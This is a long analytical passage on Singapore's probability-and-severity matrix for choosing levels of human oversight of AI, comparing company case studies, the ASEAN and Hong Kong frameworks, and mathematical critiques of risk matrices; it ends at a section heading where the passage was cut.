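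For insurance, Microsoft suggests human-over-the-loop for a chatbot that answers simple questions and passes on complex ones, but says a bot that processes claims may need a human-in-the-loop, because a rejection could harm the claimant. Sompo's approach is compatible with this because it automates only payment. Both Sompo and Ngee Ann let software give people what they asked for and leave refusals to staff. Judging the severity of each outcome separately is more precise than placing "claims processing" or "admissions" in one cell, because the same system can make one mistake that is trivial for the customer and another that is serious.

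Parkway Pantai, which runs private hospitals in Singapore, uses software from the start-up UCARE.AI to estimate patients' bills before admission. It reduced the severity of harm from wrong estimates without adding a human reviewer. For six procedures, it promised to charge the initial estimate even if the patient later needed more treatment, so the hospital bears the loss when an estimate is too low. The matrix does not include this kind of remedy, although such a guarantee protects patients more reliably than having an employee check the estimates.

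### Less supervision as the record grows

Two organisations moved from human-in-the-loop to human-over-the-loop over time. At IBM's manufacturing business in Singapore, engineers at first reviewed every prediction an AI model made about the quality of a batch of products. Later they reviewed only the batches that the model rated as high-risk. TAIGER, which sells software that extracts information from documents, asks clients to verify the extracted information during the early phase of a project and then moves them to scheduled checks.

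A company rarely knows how often a new system will fail, so it makes sense to begin with full review, count the errors, and relax the review if there are few. In IBM's version, though, once engineers stop looking at low-risk batches, they don't learn about the defects the model misses until customers return the products. TAIGER's scheduled checks are better in this respect if they include a sample of ordinary results.

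### The questions in ISAGO

The examples rely on several considerations that aren't on the matrix, most of which are in the third section of ISAGO, the self-assessment guide. There, PDPC asks whether a company has assessed the impact on affected people and organisations, and then whether it has implemented an appropriate level of human involvement. PDPC gives a practical test for each level.

- Human-in-the-loop suits decisions that human judgement can significantly improve, such as pricing for million-dollar commodity bids, and decisions that need subjective judgement, such as forecasts of market share for long-term planning.
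- Human-out-of-the-loop suits cases where reviewing every recommendation is impractical. The examples are systems that make thousands or millions of very small decisions, such as forecasting an airline's need for spare parts or restocking shops each day. PDPC adds that the company should then be able to give people simple explanations.
- Human-over-the-loop suits cases where people need to step in only sometimes. A company can set a confidence threshold and have staff review any result that falls below it, as DBS does.

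The first test improves on the matrix because it takes into account what a person would contribute, while the matrix measures only how bad things could get without one. The second test is less helpful because, as Grab's case shows, high volume makes individual approval impractical but not supervision.

The confidence threshold is the most precise of the three, and it can combine probability and severity in a way the matrix can't. Suppose a wrong decision costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and the model's answer has a probability *q* of being wrong. If reviewers caught every error, a review would be worth its cost whenever *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. The threshold for *q* is therefore *c*/*L*, which falls as errors become more severe. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, staff should review every case with more than a 1% chance of error. If the error costs $50,000, they should review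 every case above 0.01%.

PDPC doesn't give this formula, and it depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that reviewers catch the errors, which is doubtful. The second is that the model's confidence scores are accurate, so that predictions scored at 99% are right about 99% of the time. A model can give wrong predictions high scores when cases are unlike those in its training data. PDPC partly addresses this by suggesting that companies track whether new data has drifted from the training data, and that safety-critical systems pass cases to a person when the data falls outside the range the model was trained on.

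ISAGO also lists three other factors: risk appetite, the experience of the client's customers, and operational cost. These often favour less human involvement. Its example for risk appetite is that interrupting a company's transaction could stop its payroll, which is more serious than interrupting a shopper's purchase. In PDPC's compendium, the identity-checking company Callsign similarly says that a bank may want less human intervention in corporate transactions because disrupting one could have serious consequences.

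This reverses the usual reading of the matrix. Greater harm leads to less human involvement because the harm here comes from intervening. A bank has to weigh the harm to employees if it wrongly blocks a payroll against the risk of enriching a thief if it wrongly permits a transfer. Customer experience and cost are weaker reasons for reducing involvement. They are legitimate for minor decisions, but PDPC doesn't say that severe harm should outweigh them, so a company could cite them to justify removing reviewers from a decision that badly needs them.

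### What decided the level in each case

The table covers 14 decisions for which PDPC reports the level an organisation chose. It leaves out Callsign and Microsoft, whose levels depend on the client or the task. It includes Visa, which predicts which cardholders will use their cards for travel so that banks can choose whom to send offers to. To explain its choice, Visa cited the effect on cardholders and on the bank's campaign, and said it was impossible to check millions of cards by hand. The last column is an interpretation of the reasons the organisations gave.

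| Organisation and decision | Harm or concern | Level | What mainly decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab: match drivers with trips | Poor matches, little harm to life | Out of the loop | Volume and low severity |
| Suade Labs: advise on regulation | Costly breaches of the rules | In the loop | Expertise and severity |
| Suade Labs: tune the model | Wrong balance between two kinds of error | Over the loop | Users' preferences |
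| DBS: filter money-laundering alerts | Missed suspicious transactions | Over the loop | The matrix and efficiency |
| HSBC: assess loans | Harm to customers | In the loop | Regulatory scrutiny and customer base |
| MSD: predict who may leave | Unfair treatment of employees | In the loop | Severity |
| Ngee Ann Polytechnic: select interviewees | Overlooked applicants | Over the loop | Severity |
| Omada Health: suggest coaching messages | Poor health outcomes | In the loop | Coaches' knowledge of participants |
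| Visa: predict card use for travel | Effect on cardholders and campaigns | Over the loop | Volume and effect on cardholders |
| IBM: rate product batches | Release of defective products | In, then over the loop | Speed |
| RenalTeam: predict hospitalisation | Errors that affect patients' lives | In the loop | Severity |
| Sompo: sort accident claims | Fraud | Over the loop | Speed |
| City of Darwin: analyse street footage | Decisions without human review | In the loop | A policy against autonomous decisions |
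| TAIGER: extract data from documents | Extraction errors | In, then over the loop | Stage of the project |

Likely harm helped decide the level of oversight in seven of the 14 cases, and was the sole main reason in only three (MSD, Ngee Ann and RenalTeam). Volume, speed, cost or expertise helped decide it in seven, including four where harm also mattered. In the remaining four, the level depended on users' preferences, regulatory scrutiny, a general policy and the stage of the project. Someone else might classify a few cases differently, but probably not enough to make harm the usual deciding factor.

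Only Grab and DBS mention probability as a factor in choosing a level of oversight, and neither estimates it. No organisation says which of the matrix's four cells its system belongs in. Severity has more influence. MSD, RenalTeam and Suade all cite serious harm and keep a person in the loop, as PDPC intended. The companies seem to have asked how bad a mistake would be and whether a person could realistically help, which is simpler than using the matrix and perhaps better.

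### How far the examples show real use

In January 2020, Computer Weekly's *Singapore updates model AI governance framework* reported that more than 15 organisations had adopted the framework. IMDA listed eight organisations featured in the second edition and eight in the first compendium. MSD is on both lists, so the published examples cover 15 organisations, nearly all of the adopters that the press reported. Only Grab and Suade, of the eight in the second edition, illustrate the part that contains the matrix. Computer Weekly's account of DBS closely follows PDPC's, so it doesn't independently confirm how the bank used the matrix.

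Several of the companies had also helped to shape the guidance. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework First Edition* (2019) acknowledges feedback from DBS, Grab, MSD and UCARE.AI, among others. Their accounts may be accurate, but they are a poor sample of how an ordinary company would use the matrix. The four projects involving IBM, RenalTeam, Sompo and the logistics firm VersaFleet came from AI Singapore, a national programme that helped build the systems and used the Model Framework in its own checklist.

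Some companies may also have chosen their level of oversight before the framework was published. PDPC says that the organisations in its compendium "implemented or aligned" their practices with the framework, and "aligned" covers a company that made its choice first and described it in PDPC's terms later. Parkway began using UCARE.AI's software in November 2018, two months before the framework's first edition came out, yet that edition presents the software as an illustration of the framework. It classifies the software as human-out-of-the-loop but also describes a manual override, which PDPC's definition of that level excludes.

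Singapore has continued to promote the guidance and to illustrate it with company case studies. AI Verify Foundation's *Where Is Your Organisation on Your Responsible AI Journey* (2024) still directed organisations to the Model Framework, ISAGO and the compendium. In May 2026, IMDA added more than ten company case studies to its separate framework for AI agents, as reported in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026). These publications show that the authorities still consider such examples useful, but not that companies have used the matrix to choose a level of oversight. The risk impact assessments that PDPC advises companies to keep would be better evidence, because a dated assessment would show whether a company placed its system on the matrix before or after it chose the level.

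## How was the matrix reused in ASEAN, and how does Hong Kong's approach compare?

Singapore's matrix reached a much larger audience in February 2024, when the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a political and economic union, released the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. All ten countries that were members at the time, including Singapore, helped to develop the Guide. It is for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, which mainly predicts, filters or recommends rather than generating new content. Adoption is voluntary, and the Guide doesn't replace national law. But ASEAN encourages governments to consult it when they write their own policies, so an unclear passage could end up in national guidance.

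### What ASEAN copied

The Guide's section on human involvement has the same title as Singapore's and takes companies through the same steps, from the commercial objective to the regular review of risks. It also repeats PDPC's warning about stock recommendation systems. Its grid has the same axes and four labels and, like Singapore's, doesn't define where low ends and high begins.

ASEAN kept the names of the three levels and essentially kept their meanings. For human-over-the-loop, it replaced the example of satellite navigation with that of a car in "full self-driving" mode, whose driver keeps their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. This is a much better example, because the car acts by itself and the driver can override it.

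ASEAN moved PDPC's additional factors, such as reversibility and feasibility, from a footnote into the main text, where readers are less likely to miss them. But a few lines earlier, ASEAN also lists reversibility among the factors a company could consider when assessing severity or probability, so a company could count it twice. For example, a lender might justify less oversight by rating a wrongful refusal as low in severity because the applicant can appeal, and then cite the same appeal as a separate reason to reduce oversight further.

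The ASEAN Guide does not credit a source beside the matrix. Its introduction mentions the Model Framework as an example of existing guidance, and a later section recommends ISAGO as a reference. The labels, steps and examples match Singapore's so closely that there is little doubt this part of the Guide was based on them.

### What ASEAN added around the grid

ASEAN opens this part with three questions: how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and how many people the system affects. The grid has axes for only the first two, and ASEAN doesn't explain where the number of people belongs. Suppose two lenders use the same software, which wrongly refuses 1% of creditworthy applicants. A lender with 1,000 creditworthy applicants would wrongly refuse ten of them, and a lender with a million would wrongly refuse 10,000. Each applicant faces the same probability and severity of harm, so both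 lenders belong in the same cell unless they treat the number of people as part of severity. ASEAN was right to ask how many people a system affects, but companies won't know how to use the answer.

ASEAN also changed whose harm the axes cover. PDPC's definition covers the individual or organisation that a decision is about. ASEAN refers to "users and individuals involved in the AI system lifecycle", and defines a user as someone who interacts with an AI system or AI-enabled service and can be affected by its decisions. Suppose an employer uses AI to predict, without telling an employee, that she will soon resign, and the prediction leads the employer to deny her a promotion. PDPC's definition plainly covers her, but ASEAN's may not, because she never interacts with the system.

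Companies should assess the harm to every type of user, and ASEAN encourages them to give special consideration to vulnerable and marginalised people. ASEAN raises this at the point where a company chooses its level of oversight, whereas PDPC had asked about vulnerable people in its part on internal governance. ASEAN also wants companies to allow for local norms and for differences in digital maturity between countries. PDPC's argument that poor food recommendations do little harm because customers decide for themselves what to buy is weaker where many customers are new to online shopping and may take a recommendation for advice.

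ASEAN's most useful addition is a warning about "rubber stamping". If a system is usually right, its reviewer may get used to clicking "approve" and miss the occasional error. ASEAN wants reviewers to take the time to assess each output instead of accepting it for the sake of efficiency. It also asks companies to consider whether the AI's output is the only input to the decision or one of a dozen. At HSBC, for example, staff see an applicant's credit history and debts as well as the AI's score, so they have grounds for disagreeing with the score. ASEAN doesn't explain how this should affect the choice of level, but it suggests that human-in-the-loop offers little protection when the reviewer sees only the AI's output.

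Whatever level of human involvement a company chooses, ASEAN advises it to record the behaviour of the system and its users for auditing. An auditor could use this record to check how often reviewers disagree with the system. If a reviewer has approved 10,000 recommendations in a row, either the system is very accurate or the reviewer isn't checking the recommendations properly.

### The three risk bands

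Where PDPC had left the cells unassigned, ASEAN tried to give companies more direction by adding three bands of risk.

- *Minimal risk* covers systems with low severity and low probability of harm. They may run autonomously with minimal human intervention, though the company still has to be transparent about them.
- *Medium risk* calls for either full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. ASEAN doesn't define this band by severity or probability.
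- *High risk* covers systems with high severity "and/or" high probability of harm. People should control them closely, so that they can't independently make decisions with dangerous or unintended outcomes.

The "and/or" is a problem because, read literally, it puts three of the four cells in the high-risk band. The fourth falls in the minimal band, which leaves no cell for the medium band.

| Severity | Probability | Literal reading | Charitable reading |
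|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Minimal | Minimal |
| Low | High | High | Medium |
| High | Low | High | Medium |
| High | High | High | High |

The charitable reading puts the two mixed cells in the medium band. ASEAN's text gives this some support, since it recommends human-in-the-loop "in general" for systems with high severity *and* probability, this time without the "or". The medium band also lets companies choose between full and supervisory control, which suits the mixed cells because no single level would be right for every system in them. If this is what ASEAN meant, it improved on the matrix by giving companies a default for the two clear cells and limited discretion in the others.

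ASEAN may instead have had a finer scale in mind, on which severity and probability can be moderate. EY, the professional services firm that ASEAN uses as an illustration here, similarly rates each model high, medium or low after evaluating it in nine areas of risk, including privacy, ethics and performance, and sets the human oversight accordingly. But a matrix with moderate values would need more than the four cells that ASEAN prints.

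The literal reading is much more reasonable when harm is severe but improbable than when it is frequent but trivial. Close control makes sense for an electricity supplier that might cut off a patient's ventilator, even if that is unlikely. It doesn't have to mean that a person approves every decision, so it is compatible with ASEAN's remark that human-in-the-loop would be unfeasible for high-speed trading. But the literal reading would also require close control of a music service that keeps playing songs its listeners skip, because it would count as a high-risk system, and that makes no sense. ASEAN could avoid this result by letting high severity alone, but not high probability alone, put a system in the top band.

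The wording matters because readers shorten it. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, ASEAN recommends a human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems. The council was probably thinking of systems that can do serious harm, but under the literal definition of high risk, its summary would require human approval in three of the four cells. PDPC never suggested anything so strict, and ASEAN probably didn't intend it.

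### The food retailer under both texts

PDPC's online food retailer example shows how much the bands can change the result. PDPC chose human-out-of-the-loop because the severity of harm was low, regardless of its probability. Under ASEAN's bands, the same system is minimal risk and can run autonomously if poor recommendations are rare. If they are common, the system is high risk on a literal reading, and people should control it closely.

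PDPC counts any recommendation that misses the customer's perceived needs as harm, so harm is nearly always common. If a shop displays ten products and the customer wants one, nine of the ten recommendations have failed. Almost every recommendation system would therefore be high risk.

ASEAN seems to regard product recommendations as a relatively safe use of AI. Its example of human-out-of-the-loop is an algorithm that recommends products to users without a person screening them. This example may only illustrate the term, not endorse the practice, but ASEAN also contrasts product recommendations with medical systems, for which it says the threshold for severity is likely to be lower.

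Even on the charitable reading, some conflict remains. A retailer whose recommendations are often poor would move from high to medium risk, but medium risk still calls for full or supervisory control, while PDPC accepted that neither may be necessary. Supervision might still be better in case something like the contaminated meal happens, but that danger is unrelated to how often customers see products they don't want.

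### Annex A and its questions on human involvement

The Guide ends with a template for a risk impact assessment, which ASEAN says it adapted from ISAGO. Companies write their answers in a "Response" column beside each question. Four of the questions concern human involvement.

In Question 3.1, companies assess the probability and severity of harm to users, developers or deployers, and describe that harm. ASEAN suggests listing everyone inside and outside the company whom the system affects. This is broader than the definition beside the grid, and the list would include the employee whose employer predicts her resignation. The guidance also encourages companies to include harm to themselves. A company might then report a high risk because errors are expensive for it, or conclude that human review is harmful because it costs money. Separate answers for the company and for the people outside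 it would prevent this confusion.

In question 3.2, ASEAN asks which of the three levels of human involvement is appropriate and advises companies to consider severity, probability and "other relevant factors". ASEAN left out ISAGO's practical test for each level, so companies get less help than they would from ISAGO.

Question 3.3 covers what happens after deployment. Companies can set a period for retraining the model, alert staff when performance deteriorates, and prepare response plans for particular scenarios. Question 3.4 is whether staff can take control of a safety-critical system or the system can disengage safely. ASEAN suggests designing the system to pass cases to a person when it is "significantly unsure". This approach resembles the confidence threshold DBS uses for money-laundering alerts, and it would be useful for many systems that aren't safety-critical.

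The four questions don't require a company to identify a cell or a risk band, or to say how many people the system affects, whether any of them are vulnerable, or how the company will prevent rubber stamping. The template, which is the form a busy company is most likely to use, therefore leaves out most of what ASEAN added to the Singaporean text. But a company that goes straight to the template avoids the problem with the "and/or", because it describes the harm in its own words and then has to choose a level.

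### What human involvement costs a small firm

ASEAN acknowledges that a multidisciplinary central body for overseeing AI may be too onerous for smaller companies, and says they can concentrate on managing the risks such a body would address. This is a sensible concession on the cost of governance structures, but it doesn't extend to reviewing decisions, which also costs money.

For example, if a small online grocer showed ten recommendations to each of its 200 daily visitors, an employee who spent five seconds approving each recommendation would need nearly three hours a day. A large retailer would need many more hours, but it could spread the cost of software and supervisors over many more sales. The literal reading of the high-risk band would therefore be especially hard on small firms whose products are often wrong but harmless.

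Small firms may also struggle to estimate the probability of harm, because this takes test results or a long record of decisions, and a firm that buys its software may have neither. ASEAN says that developers who supply AI systems should disclose the types of training data they used and how they managed potential bias, but error rates for customers like the firm's own would be more useful for placing a system on the matrix. ASEAN also proposes that governments provide grants for employees to learn how to use AI governance tools, which could reduce the cost of training but not of reviewing decisions.

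### National guides in Brunei and Malaysia

Brunei is the clearest example of a national adaptation. In July 2024 its technology regulator, the Authority for Info-communications Technology Industry (AITI), published the *Draft Guide on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Ethics for Brunei Darussalam* for consultation. The draft takes its definitions of human-in-the-loop, human-over-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop from Singapore's second edition, which it explicitly credits. It takes other definitions from the ASEAN Guide and draws on that guide for its seven principles.

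AITI also seems to have reused Singapore's company examples. Its "Organisation C", which has a digital care programme for obesity-related diseases, and "Organisation F", which selects diploma students through an early admissions exercise, closely resemble Omada Health and Ngee Ann Polytechnic in PDPC's compendium. AITI uses the examples to illustrate principles such as security and fairness, whereas PDPC also used them to explain the choice of human involvement.

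AITI released the final guide on 11 April 2025, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Brunei Releases Voluntary AI Guidelines to Enhance Responsibility and Trust* (2025). AITI's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics for Brunei Darussalam* still credits Singapore, and an OECD summary confirms that the three levels are part of the guide's advice on managing AI. A second edition followed a public consultation in November 2025 and covers the risks of generative AI, according to The Star's *Brunei ramps up efforts to ensure ethical AI practices* (2026). This shows that Brunei adopted Singapore's vocabulary, but not necessarily its matrix.

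ASEAN has also extended its own guidance, with a supplement on generative AI in 2025.

Malaysia began with voluntary guidance and is now considering legislation. Its science ministry released national guidelines with seven principles on 20 September 2024, according to the National AI Office's *Practical Guide*. In July 2026, the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) described a bill that would have companies evaluate the likelihood of harm, its severity and scale, and its duration. The bill treats severity and scale, meaning the number of people affected, as a single factor. The larger of the two lenders would therefore have the higher rating, which would settle the question ASEAN left open. The bill also sets a baseline of harms, including death, bodily injury and unlawful deprivation of fundamental liberty, so companies wouldn't have to define harm entirely on their own.

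The resemblance to the matrix doesn't show that Malaysia borrowed from Singapore. Likelihood and severity are standard in risk assessment, and the law firm's description doesn't attribute them to Singapore or ASEAN.

### Hong Kong's single scale

In June 2024, Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD, not to be confused with Singapore's PDPC) published its Model Personal Data Protection Framework for organisations that buy AI systems and use them with personal data. In PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), organisations consider probability and severity, as in Singapore, but also how long the impact would last and whether other measures adequately reduce the risk. PCPD places the levels of oversight on one scale, from lower to higher risk.

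A system may be human-out-of-the-loop at the lower end, but should be human-in-the-loop at the higher end. "Human-in-command" falls between them. People oversee the system and intervene whenever necessary, which is close to Singapore's human-over-the-loop.

A single scale has no empty cells, but the company still has to combine probability and severity into one rating, and PCPD gives no formula for this. It does list uses that may carry higher risk, including assessing job applicants, deciding who is eligible for welfare, evaluating creditworthiness for automated financial decisions, and analysing medical images. It adds that assessing creditworthiness tends to be riskier than personalising advertisements, because it may lead to people being denied credit. A lender will therefore find a more definite answer in Hong Kong's guidance than in Singapore's second edition.

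The table applies the three approaches to the same cases. Hong Kong's entries for food recommendations are based on the assumption that such recommendations are as harmless as personalised advertisements.

| Case | Singapore's matrix | Southeast Asian bands, read literally | Hong Kong's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food recommendations, seldom poor | Out of the loop | Minimal risk, little intervention | Out of the loop |
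| Food recommendations, often poor | Out of the loop | High risk, close control | Out of the loop |
| Automated loan decisions | No level assigned | High risk if a wrongful refusal is severe | In the loop |
| Severe but improbable harm | No level assigned | High risk, close control | Unclear |

It is unclear whether Hong Kong treats severe but improbable harm as high risk, because PCPD describes high risk in two ways. In one passage, a high-risk system is "likely to have a significant impact on individuals". In another, it is likely to produce an output that *may* have such an impact. The electricity supplier's software is certain to produce disconnection orders, and any of them may endanger someone, though a particular order is unlikely to. The software is therefore high risk under the second description but perhaps not under the first.

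As an exception, PCPD also lets a company consider human-in-command if neither of the other approaches is suitable, for instance because human-in-the-loop isn't "cost-effective or practicable". Practicability is a good reason when a system acts too fast for anyone to approve each decision, but cost is a more dangerous one, since a company could use it to avoid hiring people to review job applications. PCPD limits this danger by requiring that any remaining risk be as small as reasonably practicable and that the benefits significantly outweigh it.

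The procedure is also circular. PCPD notes that a fully autonomous system may be riskier than one that only makes recommendations, and it counts human oversight among the measures that reduce risk. But the risk rating is supposed to determine how much oversight the system needs. A recruiter could add a reviewer, conclude that the system is low risk, and use that rating to justify removing the reviewer. To avoid this, a company should rate the system as if nobody were supervising it, choose the oversight, and then assess the risk that remains.

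### Whether Hong Kong borrowed from Singapore

Hong Kong's scale is older than the ASEAN Guide. It first appeared in August 2021, in PCPD's *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with the same three levels. PCPD listed four of the higher-risk uses then and added medical imaging and therapies in 2024. Its 2021 example for human-in-command was a system whose risks were not negligible *and* for which human-in-the-loop was not cost-effective or practicable. In 2024 PCPD replaced "and" with "or", so either condition alone now seems to be enough.

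The 2021 text gave more detail about what supervisors need: an understanding of the system's limits, awareness of automation bias, and the ability to override an abnormal output or interrupt the system. The authority to intervene complements ASEAN's warning about rubber stamping, because a reviewer who notices an error can't prevent harm without it.

PCPD's documents contain evidence of Singapore's general influence. In 2021 PCPD said it had based its guidance on several others, including the Model Framework and those of the European Commission, the OECD and Japan. The 2021 references include both the second edition and ISAGO. The 2024 reference list includes the second edition again, along with three other Singaporean publications. PCPD also covers the same four subjects as Singapore in the same order: governance, human oversight, model management, and communication.

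But PCPD doesn't credit Singapore for the scale itself, and "human-in-command" isn't a Singaporean term. PCPD could have taken the idea from another of its sources or combined several. The evidence supports the claim that PCPD knew and used Singapore's guidance, but not that it adapted its scale from the matrix.

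## Are two coarse axes enough to rank the risks?

Few critics have discussed Singapore's matrix by name. One exception is *Singapore's AI Governance Framework*, greentfrapp's online summary of the first edition. It notes that PDPC did not explicitly map the matrix's cells to the three levels of human involvement, but implied that human control should increase with the probability and severity of harm. In 2019, the Non-Profit Working Group on AI objected to the focus on decisions, but not to the matrix.

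Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, describe the part on human involvement as a structured approach based on potential harm. Their concern is that voluntary compliance may not hold companies accountable as AI spreads. An opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch, a legal news site, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" can be more reassuring than meaningful, but this criticism is about reviewers, not how a company rates its risks.

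The shortage of critics is only weak evidence in the matrix's favor, since a voluntary grid that assigns no level of human involvement to any cell gives people little to object to. The more serious criticism comes from people who study risk matrices in general. They mostly had oil wells and hospitals in mind, so only some of their points apply to Singapore's version.

### What two categories per axis leave out

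Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which he calls "range compression".

Singapore's grid is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a company measures probability and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. The expected harm of each risk is its probability multiplied by its severity.

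| Risk | Severity | Probability | Cell | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.49 | Low severity, low probability | 0.24 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | High severity, low probability | 0.06 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.45 | High severity, low probability | 0.43 |
| D | 0.51 | 0.51 | High severity, high probability | 0.26 |

Risk A is in the cell that looks safest, but its expected harm is four times that of B. B and C share a cell, although C's expected harm is about seven times as large. C also has a higher expected harm than D, which is in the cell that looks most dangerous. A company that assigned its one spare reviewer by cell alone would choose B over A, and D over C.

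The cells determine which of two risks has the greater expected harm only when one risk is low on both axes and the other is high on both. If risks are spread evenly across the grid, that is true of one random pair in eight. A risk from a mixed cell (high on one axis and low on the other) usually has greater expected harm than a low-low risk, but on the same assumption it has less in about 17% of such pairs.

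The grid ranks the extremes correctly. Every low-low risk has an expected harm below 0.25, and every high-high risk has one above it. This satisfies a condition that Cox calls weak consistency, which requires every risk in a matrix's top category to be greater than every risk in its bottom category. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), on the blog Eight to Late, explains the condition step by step.

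A matrix needs at least three categories to meet this condition. A line through points of equal expected harm curves diagonally down the grid, while cell borders are vertical or horizontal. If a cell in the highest category shares an edge with one in the lowest, one of these lines crosses that edge, so some risks in the lowest-category cell are greater than some in the highest-category one. A company can avoid this on Singapore's grid by using human-out-of-the-loop for risks that are low on both axes, human-over-the-loop for mixed ones and human-in-the-loop for those that are high on both.

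Cox has a second condition, "between-ness", which no two-by-two grid can meet. A risk that grows steadily from the lowest category to the highest should pass through an intermediate one. On Singapore's grid, the low-low and high-high cells touch at the corner. If the company revises its probability and severity estimates for risk A from 0.49 to 0.51, expected harm rises by only 8%, but the system moves from no supervision to an employee approving every decision. A careful company would notice that the system was close to both dividing lines if it had recorded the estimates as well as the cell.

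### When the ranking is worse than chance

One of Cox's results concerns risks that become less probable as they become more severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate it for a two-by-two matrix whose mixed cells count as medium risk. If, for example, probability and severity always add up to 0.75, a harm with a severity of 0.6 has a probability of 0.15, and a harm with a severity of 0.1 has a probability of 0.65. No risk can be high on both axes, because the total would have to exceed 1.

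If *s* is severity, expected harm is now *s* × (0.75 − *s*). Risks with *s* between 0.25 and 0.5 fall in the low-low cell. Their expected harm is 0.125 at either limit and higher in between, peaking at 0.141 when *s* is 0.375. The rest of the line falls in the mixed cells, where expected harm is never above 0.125. Every "medium" risk on the line therefore has lower expected harm than every "low" risk on it.

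Suppose severity varies evenly along this line, and a company ranks the risks by category, tossing a coin when two risks share a category. It would put about 28% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% if it tossed a coin for every pair.

A fixed total is artificial, but severe harms do tend to be rare. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management has made serious hazards less frequent. The same is probably true of AI, since a hospital is likely to test a diagnostic system much more thoroughly than a clothing store tests its recommendations.

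The three researchers then looked for the problem in real data on infections in Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). HIV was very severe but had a frequency of about one in a million, while the much milder Epstein-Barr virus had a frequency of 90%. Their matrix, which had five levels of severity and six of frequency, still put the greater risks in the higher category, but its low-risk category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Wrong rankings appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem was real but had limited practical scope in this case.

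This is mildly reassuring about matrices with many levels, but less so about a matrix with only two. The test was also easy to pass, because the researchers assigned severity scores by judgement and then used the same scores to calculate the risks they checked the matrix against. It therefore couldn't reveal a misjudged severity.

Singapore's matrix doesn't quite match Cox's example, because PDPC didn't label the mixed cells as medium risk. In the food retailer example, it treats trivial harm the same way whether it is frequent or rare. A company that followed this approach would rank risks by severity alone. When probability and severity add up to 0.75, it would put about 39% of pairs in the right order, which is better than 28% but worse than tossing a coin. The ASEAN Guide is closer to Cox's example, since its risk bands place both mixed cells above the low-low cell.

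### Whether expected harm is the right measure

These results assume that a company should rank risks by expected harm, which is debatable when some harms are permanent. Suppose each decision by one system has a 1 in 100 chance of costing a customer $100, and each decision by another has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. If the company values a life at $10 million, expected harm is $1 per decision for both. But the company can refund a customer and can't reverse a death. It could reasonably supervise the second system more closely, and the matrix allows this by keeping severity separate from probability. PDPC's footnote on reversibility supports the same choice.

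This is a good reason to rank a severe risk above a mild one, but it doesn't help a company compare two severe risks. If the line between low and high probability were at 0.5, a 1 in 10 million chance of death and a 1 in 3 chance of death would both count as "high severity, low probability", even though the second is clearly a much greater risk.

Critics of the matrix also have trouble showing that its rankings are wrong. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that ranks show only order, so multiplying them is meaningless. If a company knows that death is worse than losing a job but can't say how much worse, it can't calculate expected harm, and so it can't show that the matrix ranked those two risks wrongly. Krisper proposes abandoning risk matrices, estimating a realistic range for each quantity, and combining the ranges through simulations. This is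 practical for financial losses, but somebody still has to decide what number to put on the harm from a wrong diagnosis.

### Where low ends and high begins

PDPC gives no thresholds for either axis, though other organisations that use risk matrices often do. In Northern Ireland's health service, HSC Business Services Organisation's *Model matrix* (2026) has five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. It describes a negligible injury as one that needs little or no treatment and no time off. In the version of the National Health Service (NHS) scale that Vatanpour and colleagues used, a minor injury lengthens a hospital stay by one to three days and a major one by more than 15 days.

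The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example of a likelihood band defined entirely in numbers, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year on one site. This definition also sets the time period, which PDPC does not specify.

The position of the dividing lines can change the result completely. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who reviewed 30 papers that recommended risk matrices for the oil and gas industry. They found that a small change in the ranges that defined each category could lead to a large change in priorities. On Singapore's grid, lowering both lines from 0.5 to 0.45 would move risk A from the low-low cell to the high-high cell without any change to the system. Some of the paper's other criticisms concern the numerical scores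 that companies assign to each category, which Singapore's matrix doesn't have.

They also note that a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million would put a loss of that size in the same category as one of $50 billion. The high-severity category on Singapore's grid is at least as broad, since it could include both a long period without credit and a death.

Severity is hard to rate even with a clear threshold, because the same mistake can have very different consequences. When a loan is wrongly refused, one applicant may lose an afternoon and another may lose a house. One assessor might rate the typical case and another the worst case, and PDPC doesn't say which to use. Cox warns that, for reasons like this, different users of a matrix may give the same risk opposite ratings.

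Evidence from other fields suggests that raters often disagree. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of risk matrices. Research on hazards in public leisure activities also found that assessors could differ enormously over the same hazard. A simple test of Singapore's matrix would be to give ten companies the same description of an AI system and count how many choose the same cell.

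Under the NHS guidance, a matrix should be simple to use and give consistent results when staff in different roles use it. PDPC's matrix is simple, but it is unlikely to give consistent results because it doesn't describe each level. PDPC could fairly reply that a hospital and a clothing store can't share a definition of severe harm, but each could still write down its own thresholds before rating any particular system. It would then be harder to change them later to get the rating it wanted.

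### The company's interest in a low rating

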